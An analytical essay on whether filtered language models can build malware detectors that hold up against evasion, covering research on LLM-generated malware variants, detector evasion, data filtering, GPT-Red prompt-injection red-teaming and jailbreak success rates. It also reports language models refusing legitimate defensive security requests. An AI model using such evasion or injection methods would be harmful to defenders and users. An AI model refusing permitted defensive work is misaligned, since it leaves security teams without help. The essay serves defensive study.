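The language model had to be able to edit JavaScript, but this design did not require it to be able to write code that steals passwords. The original script already stole them, the behaviour tool checked that the edited versions still did, and the detector's score showed which edits helped evade detection.

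Unit 42 then tested whether training on rewritten scripts improved its detector. It generated 10,000 rewritten versions of real phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier, and added them to the training data. The detection rate on real scripts from 2022 and later rose by 10%. This test is more convincing than most in this field because the later scripts came from real attackers, not from the generator that produced the added training data.

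The 10% increase could be relative or in percentage points. If the old detector caught 60 of every 100 later scripts, the new one could have caught either 66 or 70. Unit 42 also gives no false-positive rate for the comparison, so part of the gain may come from the new detector flagging more scripts overall, including harmless ones.

The experiment also does not isolate what the language model contributed. Unit 42 suggests that retraining made the detector less sensitive to superficial changes, but an ordinary *obfuscator*, a tool that automatically makes code hard to read, also produces such changes. Unit 42 found that the language model's code looked more natural than the obfuscator's. Its text was also about as random as the original's, whereas the obfuscator's was more random. A detector trained on the obfuscator's output could therefore learn to recognise traces of the obfuscator instead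 of the malicious code, which is a reason to expect better training data from the language model. Testing this would require retraining a second detector on the same number of scripts from the obfuscator, and Unit 42 reports no such test.

*LLMalMorph* (Akil, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite the source code of ten malware samples. Its results also suggest that ordinary programming changes can substantially reduce detection. Rewriting one ransomware program with the "Optimization" strategy lowered its detection rate on public scanning services from 84% to 74%. Another sample's rate fell from 50% to an average of 37%, and to 6% with the most effective strategy.

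Akil and colleagues compared their language model's variants with those of MalGuise, which changes a compiled program's control flow. VirusTotal's scanners flagged the language model's variants less often than MalGuise's for all but one sample, where the rates were about the same, but MalGuise got three samples past a learned detector with a single variant each. The comparison covers only evasion, so it doesn't show which variants would make better training data. The language model also needed the malware's source code, which a defender who has captured only the compiled program may not have.

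*LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (Lan and Nait-Abdesselam, 2025) uses language models to choose changes to an app's features without rewriting any code. One model adds a feature to the app's Drebin feature list. A second model, which isn't told which feature was added, classifies the new list and explains its verdict. If the verdict is "malicious", the first model uses the explanation to add another feature or replace the last one. Once the verdict is "benign", the attack tries the list on the target detector.

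Both models could look up information in Google's public documentation for Android developers. The attack success rate was as high as 97%, with an average of three attempts per sample. Retraining the detectors on these attacks lowered the success rate by more than 30% on average.

This is good evidence that ordinary documentation can help a model choose misleading features, but weaker evidence about working attacks, because the models edited only lists of features and nobody rebuilt the apps. The attack only adds features, so a monotone detector would resist it. The second model also had to recognise malware fairly well, because its judgement replaced the detector's score.

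### How much variety a model produces

The experiments with adversarial training showed that varied attacks make better training data. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) measured how much variety Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, produces when it writes the same malicious program many times.

The program had four parts. One found certain files, one encrypted them, one sent them to a server, and a main script connected the other three. Claude wrote each part in Lua, a small programming language with few built-in functions, so it had to write more of the code itself. For the first three parts, a second copy of the model wrote tests, and any errors went back to the first copy to fix. A conventional program then checked that the files arrived intact at a simulated server. Hortea and colleagues collected 100 working programs from a plain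 description of the task, and another 100 after telling the model to vary its code and showing it a record of its earlier versions.

They measured the distance between two programs by counting the edits needed to turn the structure of one into that of the other, then dividing by the number of elements in the larger one. If two programs differ by 35 edits and the larger has 100 elements, their distance is 0.35. They also used a clustering method that groups programs with several close neighbours and leaves the rest ungrouped.

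| Part | Average distance, plain description | Average distance, told to vary | Left ungrouped, told to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.35 | 0.38 | 93% |
| Encryption | 0.38 | 0.43 | 88% |
| Sending files | 0.24 | 0.26 | 2% |
| Main script | 0.09 | 0.38 | 90% |

The model varied its code considerably without being asked, except in the main script. Instructing it to vary the code made the largest difference there, raising the share of ungrouped programs from 0% to 90%. For finding files, the share was already 91% without the instruction.

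The clustering percentages are less informative than they look because Hortea and colleagues defined "close" separately for each set of programs. For the part that sends files, the share of ungrouped programs fell from 81% to 2% when the model had to vary its code, even though the average distance between programs rose slightly, because the distance that counted as "close" was seven times as large. The high percentages elsewhere mean that this method found few groups at the chosen settings, but another method or setting might find more.

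Simple signatures still detected the variants. A single short sequence of code identified all 100 versions of the main script and all 100 versions of the part that sends files, with or without the instruction to vary the code. The other parts needed at most three signatures. These sequences contained the file and function names that connect the parts, and those names never changed.

Hortea and colleagues call this variety "wide but shallow". Much of the shallowness comes from their set-up, which required separate parts that fit together in a fixed way. They acknowledge that malware written as a single piece might not share such sequences. They did not run the signatures on harmless programs, so the false-positive rate is unknown, and they did not test whether the generated malware evaded any detector in use.

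Most of the variety came from general computer science. The model searched folders in different orders and used ciphers modelled on published designs. Taken separately, the parts resemble those of a backup program, which also finds files, encrypts them and sends them to a server. Hortea and colleagues had to work around the model's safeguards. But such safeguards make a model refuse a task it can do, whereas filtering is supposed to remove the ability.

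After discounts for repeated text in the instructions, each working program cost an average of $0.41 from the plain description and $0.73 with the instruction to vary. The model got every part right at the first attempt in 79 of 100 cases with the plain description and 63 of 100 with the instruction to vary.

Hortea and colleagues also tested seven small models, with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters, on writing the part that finds files. The five smallest never produced a working program. The second largest succeeded in 0.5% of its attempts, and the largest in 126 of 2,480, or 5.1%. The models called functions that don't exist, left blocks of code unfinished and inserted ordinary sentences into the code.

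Programs from the largest of the small models scored higher for variety than Claude's, with an average distance of 0.45. Hortea and colleagues attribute this to errors rather than useful variation, although these programs had passed the tests. Finding files with a certain extension is a common programming exercise, so these models lacked basic programming skill. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about how a large filtered model that can program well would perform.

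### Attacking and defending agents at Amazon

Intrusion detection requires variants of attackers' actions as well as files. In *How Amazon uses AI agents to anticipate and counter cyber threats* (2025), Amazon describes Autonomous Threat Analysis, a system that generates such variants and improves detection rules in response. Amazon engineers built a prototype in 48 hours at an internal event in August 2024. The prototype found a gap in a detection rule and wrote a better one.

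The system has two groups of AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and act over many steps. ZenML's *AI-Powered Autonomous Threat Analysis for Cybersecurity at Scale* (2025) summarises how they work together:

1. Attacking agents carry out variants of a technique on isolated machines that imitate Amazon's own systems.
2. The machines record what happened. A variant counts only if logs from a particular machine show that it ran.
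3. Defending agents search the same logs to see whether the existing rules detect the variant.
4. If the rules miss it, the defending agents write or improve a rule and test it.
5. A security specialist decides whether to put the new rule into use.

The logs prevent false reports of success, a common problem with language models. They also make up for some gaps in the agents' knowledge. When a variant fails, an agent reads the error message and tries again, usually succeeding within three further attempts. The whole cycle takes about four hours, compared with weeks for manual testing. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Amazon says the system can test more than 200 techniques in 90 minutes.

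Amazon's main example is the *reverse shell*, in which a compromised computer connects to the attacker's machine and accepts commands from it. The agents produced and ran 37 variants in Python. In a test on 64 generated variants and one hour of activity records from Amazon's production systems, the improved rule caught every attack and raised no false alarms (precision and recall of 1.00).

An hour of records can reveal a rule that constantly raises false alarms, but not one that raises them occasionally. If a rule raised one false alarm a day at random times, there would be a 96% chance of seeing none in a given hour. Attacks are also much rarer on most networks than in this test, so a few false alarms would lower precision much more there.

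The perfect recall applies only to variants that Amazon's own agents generated. Even if the 64 variants were a random sample of what attackers do, a rule that misses 4% of attacks would have a 7% chance of catching all 64. More seriously, real attackers may use variants that the agents never tried. The test shows that the rule closed the gaps the agents had found. To measure the rule's resistance to an adaptive attacker, Amazon would need to run a new search against the finished rule and report how often the resulting variants evade it.

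### What the variants are worth as training data

Researchers have mostly judged generators by how many detectors they fool. Rullo points out that this leaves their value to defenders largely unexplored, and his experiment is one of the few to compare generators by how much they help defenders. He retrained the same detector on each generator's output and tested it on later malware from the same family. He did not include a language model among the generators.

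The results depended heavily on the malware family. For one family, 49 files from the most productive technique raised detection to only four samples in ten, and adding files from other techniques that had helped little did not improve the result. For another, five files from the same technique raised detection from nine samples in ten to all ten. When Rullo retrained on the output of all eleven techniques, the share of harmless programs flagged rose above 10% for three families.

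Rullo found that the useful files were those whose internal representations were far from the original malware's. By this measure, code that looks very different to a programmer may add little. When Hortea and colleagues told Claude to vary its encryption code, they got 100 different designs, but a neural network that represents the meaning of code placed them all in one group. A detector that used similar representations would probably learn little more from 100 of these programs than from a few, and it might recognise them without further training. A detector that used the code's structure could benefit much more.

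The case for using language models to harden detectors therefore rests mainly on Unit 42's result, which shows that rewritten malware can help against later attacks. But a generator that is cheaper to run might have worked as well.

### New forms and new methods

Premise 4 is too broad, because much of the work of making attack variants is ordinary programming.

| Way of making variants | Knowledge needed | Does general programming skill supply it? |
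|---|---|---|
| Mechanical changes | File formats and which parts can safely change | Yes |
| Guided or learned search | A list of safe changes and feedback from a detector | Yes, along with basic machine learning |
| Rewriting by a language model | The programming language and a way to test behaviour | Mostly |
| New methods of attack | How intrusions work and what attackers need to achieve | Only in part |

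The first three change the form of existing malware. In Rullo's example of the fourth, a ransomware family might switch from encrypting files directly to injecting its code into another running program, which then encrypts them. The purpose is the same, but renaming variables or adding harmless code would never produce this change in behavior.

Amazon's agents also do some of this more demanding work. In one test, they simulated a complete intrusion, from exploring a network to moving between its machines, and found two new opportunities for detection in under an hour. Error messages can help an agent repair a failed step, but the agent must first be able to identify which steps are worth trying. Premise 4 is much more plausible for attacks of this kind.

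These experiments don't show what a filtered model can do, even for changes of form. They used general-purpose models, and none was designed to test a model trained without offensive security content. The edits in Unit 42's experiment are routine in harmless code, but a filtered model might make more mistakes when editing malicious code, which it has rarely or never seen. A behaviour test would catch many of those mistakes, but the model would need more attempts.

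## What a model without offensive training lacks

Developers who don't want a language model to help attackers can limit it in four ways, only one of which produces a filtered model. This matters to defenders because a model that was never trained on material about attacks has different gaps from one that was trained on it but refuses to answer questions about it.

| Intervention | When it happens | What the model keeps |
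|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | Before the model reads the text | General skills and whatever the filter missed |
| Leaving out offensive training tasks | In later stages of training | What it read about attacks, without the practice |
| Unlearning | After training | Often much of the knowledge, in suppressed form |
| Refusal | When a user makes a request | All of its abilities |

*Unlearning* adjusts a finished model to suppress what it knows about a subject. *Fine-tuning*, which is further training on a small set of examples, can usually undo it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites several studies in which a few steps of fine-tuning were enough, and concludes that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. Refusal leaves the ability in place, and attackers can sometimes get past it with a *jailbreak*, a request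 written to bypass a model's safeguards.

### Keeping knowledge out of a model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out whole documents to remove knowledge of biology that could stand in for knowledge of biological weapons. A quick first check flags documents that contain enough terms from a list of suspicious words and passes the rest, about 92% of the pretraining text. A trained classifier can then check the flagged documents and remove only those it classifies as hazardous. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document.

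They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, on 550 billion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the hazardous topics, with no measurable loss on unrelated ones. Fine-tuning them on hazardous text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens did not fully restore the missing knowledge. By this measure, filtering was more than ten times as durable as the best methods applied after training.

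Document filtering also removes a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) notes that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Computer security would probably be harder to filter than biology. A description of how malware hides from scanners is useful both to people who write malware and to people who build scanners, and no classifier can tell from the text which use it will serve.

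Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. If a news report about a data breach contains a few lines of attack code, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole report, but a token filter can remove just the code. One version of their method leaves the flagged tokens in the model's input but does not train the model to predict them. The other replaces them with a blank marker.

The goal of this study was to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology. With blank markers, the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored near chance on medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models,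 although all the models were far smaller than today's commercial ones.

Any filter will miss some text, and a capable model may learn a lot from a few missed examples. *Selective gradient masking*, the method that Shilov and colleagues developed, is meant to limit this damage:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject.
2. Text that a classifier has labelled as belonging to the subject changes only the reserved part.
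3. Text that is clearly about something else trains the rest of the network while the reserved part is switched off.
4. Text without a confident label can change the whole network.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

In the fourth step, unlabelled text about the unwanted subject mostly changed the reserved part of the network, which had already specialised in that subject, so less of the knowledge leaked into the rest than might be expected. Shilov and colleagues used the method to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, and biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. When some of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the method removed more Spanish than filtering did. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning after either this method or strict filtering, compared with 13 million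 after unlearning. However, strict filtering had also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

The evidence about filtered models and detection is still indirect, because none of these studies filtered out offensive security content or measured how well a model detects evasive malware. A direct test of the argument would compare two models that differ only in whether their pretraining data included such content. Each model would build a detector or act as one, and the same adaptive attacker would then try to evade both.

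It is also uncertain how well the results would carry over to security, because much of the work of making attack variants is ordinary programming, which a developer would want the model to keep. Filtering might reduce a model's ability to attack computers by less than it reduced these models' knowledge of biology or medicine, so it would hinder attackers less but leave the model more useful to defenders.

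### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information provided in context, for example by a search tool. A security team could take advantage of this by giving a filtered model reports on a malware family, a record of what a suspicious program did in a sandbox, or a list of the changes attackers can make.

Attackers can supply documents too, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. *Circuit breaking*, which trains a model so that harmful material scrambles its internal processing, complemented filtering well. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. Circuit breaking would also create a problem for defenders if it worked as intended on security material, because the model could not make sense of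 the malware reports meant to fill its gaps.

The experiments tested single questions, with no long tasks or tool use. Analysing a large program over many steps is harder than answering a question from a relevant document, and the model also has to identify when it needs a document and what to search for. A filtered model may not recognise a technique that was missing from its training data.

### Claude Opus 5 and the effect of leaving out practice

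The nearest thing to a natural experiment is Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, which Anthropic did not deliberately train on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model compares it with the older Opus 4.8 and with Claude Mythos 5, the company's strongest cybersecurity model at the time. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic had also withheld cyber-focused training from Opus 4.8. All three models were tested with their safeguards switched off.

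| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software: found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source software: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Simulated multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

An *exploit* is an input or program that uses a flaw to make software do what the attacker wants. In the open-source test, each model received about 830 starting points in 228 projects, with no hints about where the flaws were. Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but rarely turned them into complete exploits. Four and thirteen are small numbers out of 830, so this test alone would be weak evidence of a difference in skill. The Firefox test showed the same pattern with many more successes.

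Differences other than offensive training could explain the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, so the comparison doesn't establish that a model without such training can find weaknesses, as a defender needs to, but cannot exploit them. The gap also depended on the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, had an early version of Opus 5 attack simulated company networks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5. The early version of Opus 5 completed one of these attacks from start to finish in eight of ten attempts.

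Neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5 had cyber-focused training, yet Opus 5 produced about six times as many working Firefox exploits. Anthropic attributes Opus 5's cyber skills to general improvements in the model. If that is right, leaving out offensive training isn't enough to keep a model's offensive ability constant, because better programming and reasoning will raise it.

By September the gap between the Opus and Mythos models had closed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the new model matched or exceeded both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the document. On the simulated multi-stage attacks, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6%, Mythos 5.1 61.7% and Opus 5 53.0%, according to 三村 (2026), in *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開 GPT-6 Astra・Opus 5との性能比較、サイバー能力と安全対策を整理*. Opus 5 had scored 33.7% in July, so these scores cannot be combined with the July ones. General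 improvement may have closed the gap, but Anthropic may also have trained Opus 5.5 differently.

All of this concerns whether a model practised attacks, not whether material about them was filtered out of its training data. Opus 5 learned from a broad mix of internet text and other data, so it could read about attacks even though it did not practise them. The tests also measured how well a model attacks software, and a model could be good at that without being good at recognising disguised malware, or the reverse.

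### Judging samples and writing detectors

The knowledge a filtered model would lack depends on its job. It would have seen few descriptions of malware, so if it judges samples itself, by reading a program's code or a record of its behaviour, it might not recognise a well-known trick or understand why a particular combination of actions is suspicious. For example, it could mistake ransomware for a backup program.

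Rathi and Radford's results suggest that a model trained on filtered data can still have some judgement about the filtered subject. Their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did, so they could evidently recognise a subject they knew little about. Telling ransomware from backup software is harder, because the two programs do similar things for different purposes. Labelled examples and sandbox records in the prompt would help. GRIDAI's language model uses a similar approach, comparing each new sample with stored attacks.

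These examples cover only known attacks. A filtered judge would probably be weakest against unfamiliar methods, which an adaptive attacker would look for. An unfiltered model's training would cover more of the known methods, but this would not make it robust either. In McFadden and colleagues' experiments, detectors that kept learning from current malware remained easy to evade, because they had not learned from attacks on themselves.

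Filtering should do less harm if the model writes and trains a separate detector. The detector learns what malware looks like from labelled samples, so the model doesn't have to know. The model does need to know what attackers can do, but a person can supply that in a sentence. For example, if told that attackers can add any harmless component to an app but cannot remove the code that sends premium messages, a model could work out that the invented detector should have no negative weights. This takes some mathematics but no knowledge of how to write malware.

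The description has to be right, and a filtered model might not notice an error in it. But checking it often doesn't require specifically offensive knowledge. Incer and colleagues, for example, merged two features because a Windows program can load the same library in two ways, which any Windows programmer might know. A defender can find other limits, such as which objects a malicious PDF needs, by experimenting on captured files in a sandbox.

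### Leaving the attacks to another model

A filtered model is least suited to generating attacks, though it could still do part of the work. Given the three harmless components and the invented detector's weights, it could easily write a program that tries all eight combinations and reports which ones evade detection. It could probably also set up a more sophisticated search if it had a stock of code fragments and the tools to insert them. It would be at a greater disadvantage if it had to devise a new method of intrusion.

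According to premise 5, the model that supplies the detection must also generate the attacks. The theorems about attack oracles don't require this, and existing systems already divide the work. Unit 42 used a language model to rewrite scripts for training a separate detector, and Amazon assigns attack and defence to different agents.

The largest published example of this division is a defense of language models against *prompt injection*. In this attack, someone hides instructions in something that a model will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model obeys the attacker instead of its user. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find such attacks. OpenAI then used the attacks to train another model, GPT-5.6, to resist them.

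GPT-Red learned by attacking several defending models, which trained at the same time. In each round, a defender worked on an ordinary task, and GPT-Red could alter one thing the defender would read. GPT-Red could try several versions before submitting one, and automatic checks rejected any attack that broke the rules. GPT-Red earned a reward if the defender followed the attack's instructions, while the defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing its task.

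Several findings match those for malware detectors. Defenders became more robust when trained against attackers that also learned during training than against fixed attackers. An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow range of attacks, while training against a varied group of defenders led it to search for the weaknesses of each. The limits on what the attacker may alter also define its capability set, and the resulting robustness may not extend to attackers who can alter more.

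Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 in scenarios kept out of its training. In one exercise, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time. None of the attacks people wrote for a 2025 competition worked. In a harder test with unfamiliar kinds of task, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks. The less-than-4% figure is for GPT-Red, which also supplied the training attacks, so a different attacker might do better.

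This is good evidence that one model can generate the attacks while another becomes robust to them, but it concerns prompt injection, not malware. It also doesn't show that the defended model could lack offensive knowledge. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and GPT-5.6 was a general-purpose model that wasn't designed to lack knowledge of attacks.

GPT-5.6 was trained on attacks. If a developer hardened a filtered model the same way, the model would learn some of what the filter had kept out. This problem doesn't arise when the filtered model builds a separate malware detector, because the attacks go only into the detector's training data. A detector that only returns a score cannot explain how to write malware, although an attacker with access to it can use the score to search for malware that evades it.

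A model that judges samples is also exposed to prompt injection, because malware writers can include instructions in a file to classify it as harmless. A model without offensive training would need protection against this, and training on prompt injection attacks from a system such as GPT-Red could provide it without teaching the model to write malware.

Anthropic uses a similar division of labour for the classifiers that screen conversations with Claude for harmful cyber requests. These classifiers are also detectors, and people try to evade them with jailbreaks. Anthropic trains them on examples of harmful exchanges and repeatedly adds new attacks from automated *red-teamers*, which are models that simulate attackers. The classifier only has to recognise the attacks these models generate.

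### Testing the finished detector

A filtered model could run much of a robustness test. It could submit altered files to the detector, check in a sandbox that they still work, and count how many get through. But it would be weak at judging the attacker, because if an attack failed, it might not be able to tell whether the detector was strong or the attacker had overlooked an obvious approach.

Outside testers can make up for this, as they did for the developers of PEberus. Anthropic's tests of the safeguards on Opus 5 are another example. An attacking model without safeguards made as many as 400 calls in each test, learned which requests had been blocked, and could go back and try another approach. Its success rate was very low. Three outside companies then looked for weaknesses. One spent about 100 hours and completed one of the harmful tasks, using prompts written specifically for that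 task. The other two completed none.

Premise 5 is therefore false, and the argument does not establish that a filtered model cannot supply evasion-robust detection. It is more plausible that a filtered model would have little chance of building a robust detector if it had no malware samples, no description of what attackers can do and no one to attack the detector. It would have even less chance of showing that the detector was robust. An unfiltered model in that position could at least try to invent the attacks itself.

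### Who holds the generator

Filtering the defender's model reduces the number of people with access to offensive abilities. But if a separate model generates the attacks, that model still has those abilities, and an attacker who obtained it could use it directly. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for the generator, and developers need to decide who may use it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as a single model offered with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, and its safeguards block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

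Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a wider system the company introduced in October. Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access, depending on their work. Models on general release block most cyber work, because the skills that help a security team find and fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it. According to 三村, Opus 5.5 passes many sensitive requests from ordinary users to the older Opus 4.8.

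Restrictions on a model can depend on who is likely to use a skill as well as on the skill itself. Opus 5 lets anyone look for flaws in source code, which software developers do routinely. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, which attackers often have to work from because they lack the source code. Vetted defenders can apply for exemptions, including one for businesses that want to test their own security by simulating attacks.

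Access rules work only while the restricted ability is hard to obtain elsewhere. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run and modify it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) examines an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete exploits without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI, published the assessment, but others can examine the model themselves.

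Anthropic had released its first model with comparable abilities only five months earlier, and only to selected defenders, who used the time to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. This suggests that restricted access can give defenders a valuable head start, but perhaps a short one. Defenders also need nobody's permission to use an open-weight model as an attack generator. A company could use one alongside a filtered model, although filtering would then do little to keep offensive abilities from attackers, who can download the open-weight model too.

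### When a capable model refuses to help

A model can have all the knowledge defenders need and still refuse to help them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that language models refused defensive requests containing security-sensitive terms 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral language. They refused 34.3% of requests for help with malware analysis, which defenders need when a new sample gets past a detector.

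A refusal and a lack of knowledge have different remedies, though they may look much the same to a user. A developer can make a refusing model more useful by correcting its safeguards. Anthropic did some of this with Opus 5, which blocks far fewer defensive coding tasks than the earlier Fable 5. The developer can also exempt vetted users from the safeguards, which gives them the model's full abilities at once. Removing safeguards wouldn't give a filtered model the knowledge it lacks, so its users would have to supply that knowledge or turn to another model.

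A model's refusal to analyse a piece of malware also doesn't show whether the model could have done so without offensive text in its training data. To measure the effect of filtering out that text, researchers would have to switch off refusals in both the filtered and the unfiltered model.

Selective gradient masking might eventually let a developer produce both an attack generator and a filtered model from a single training run. The model retains the unwanted knowledge until the developer sets the reserved part of the network to zero, so the developer could in principle keep the intact version for vetted defenders and release the other to everyone else. Shilov and colleagues have tested the method only on small models, and the intact version would need the same protection as any other attack generator.
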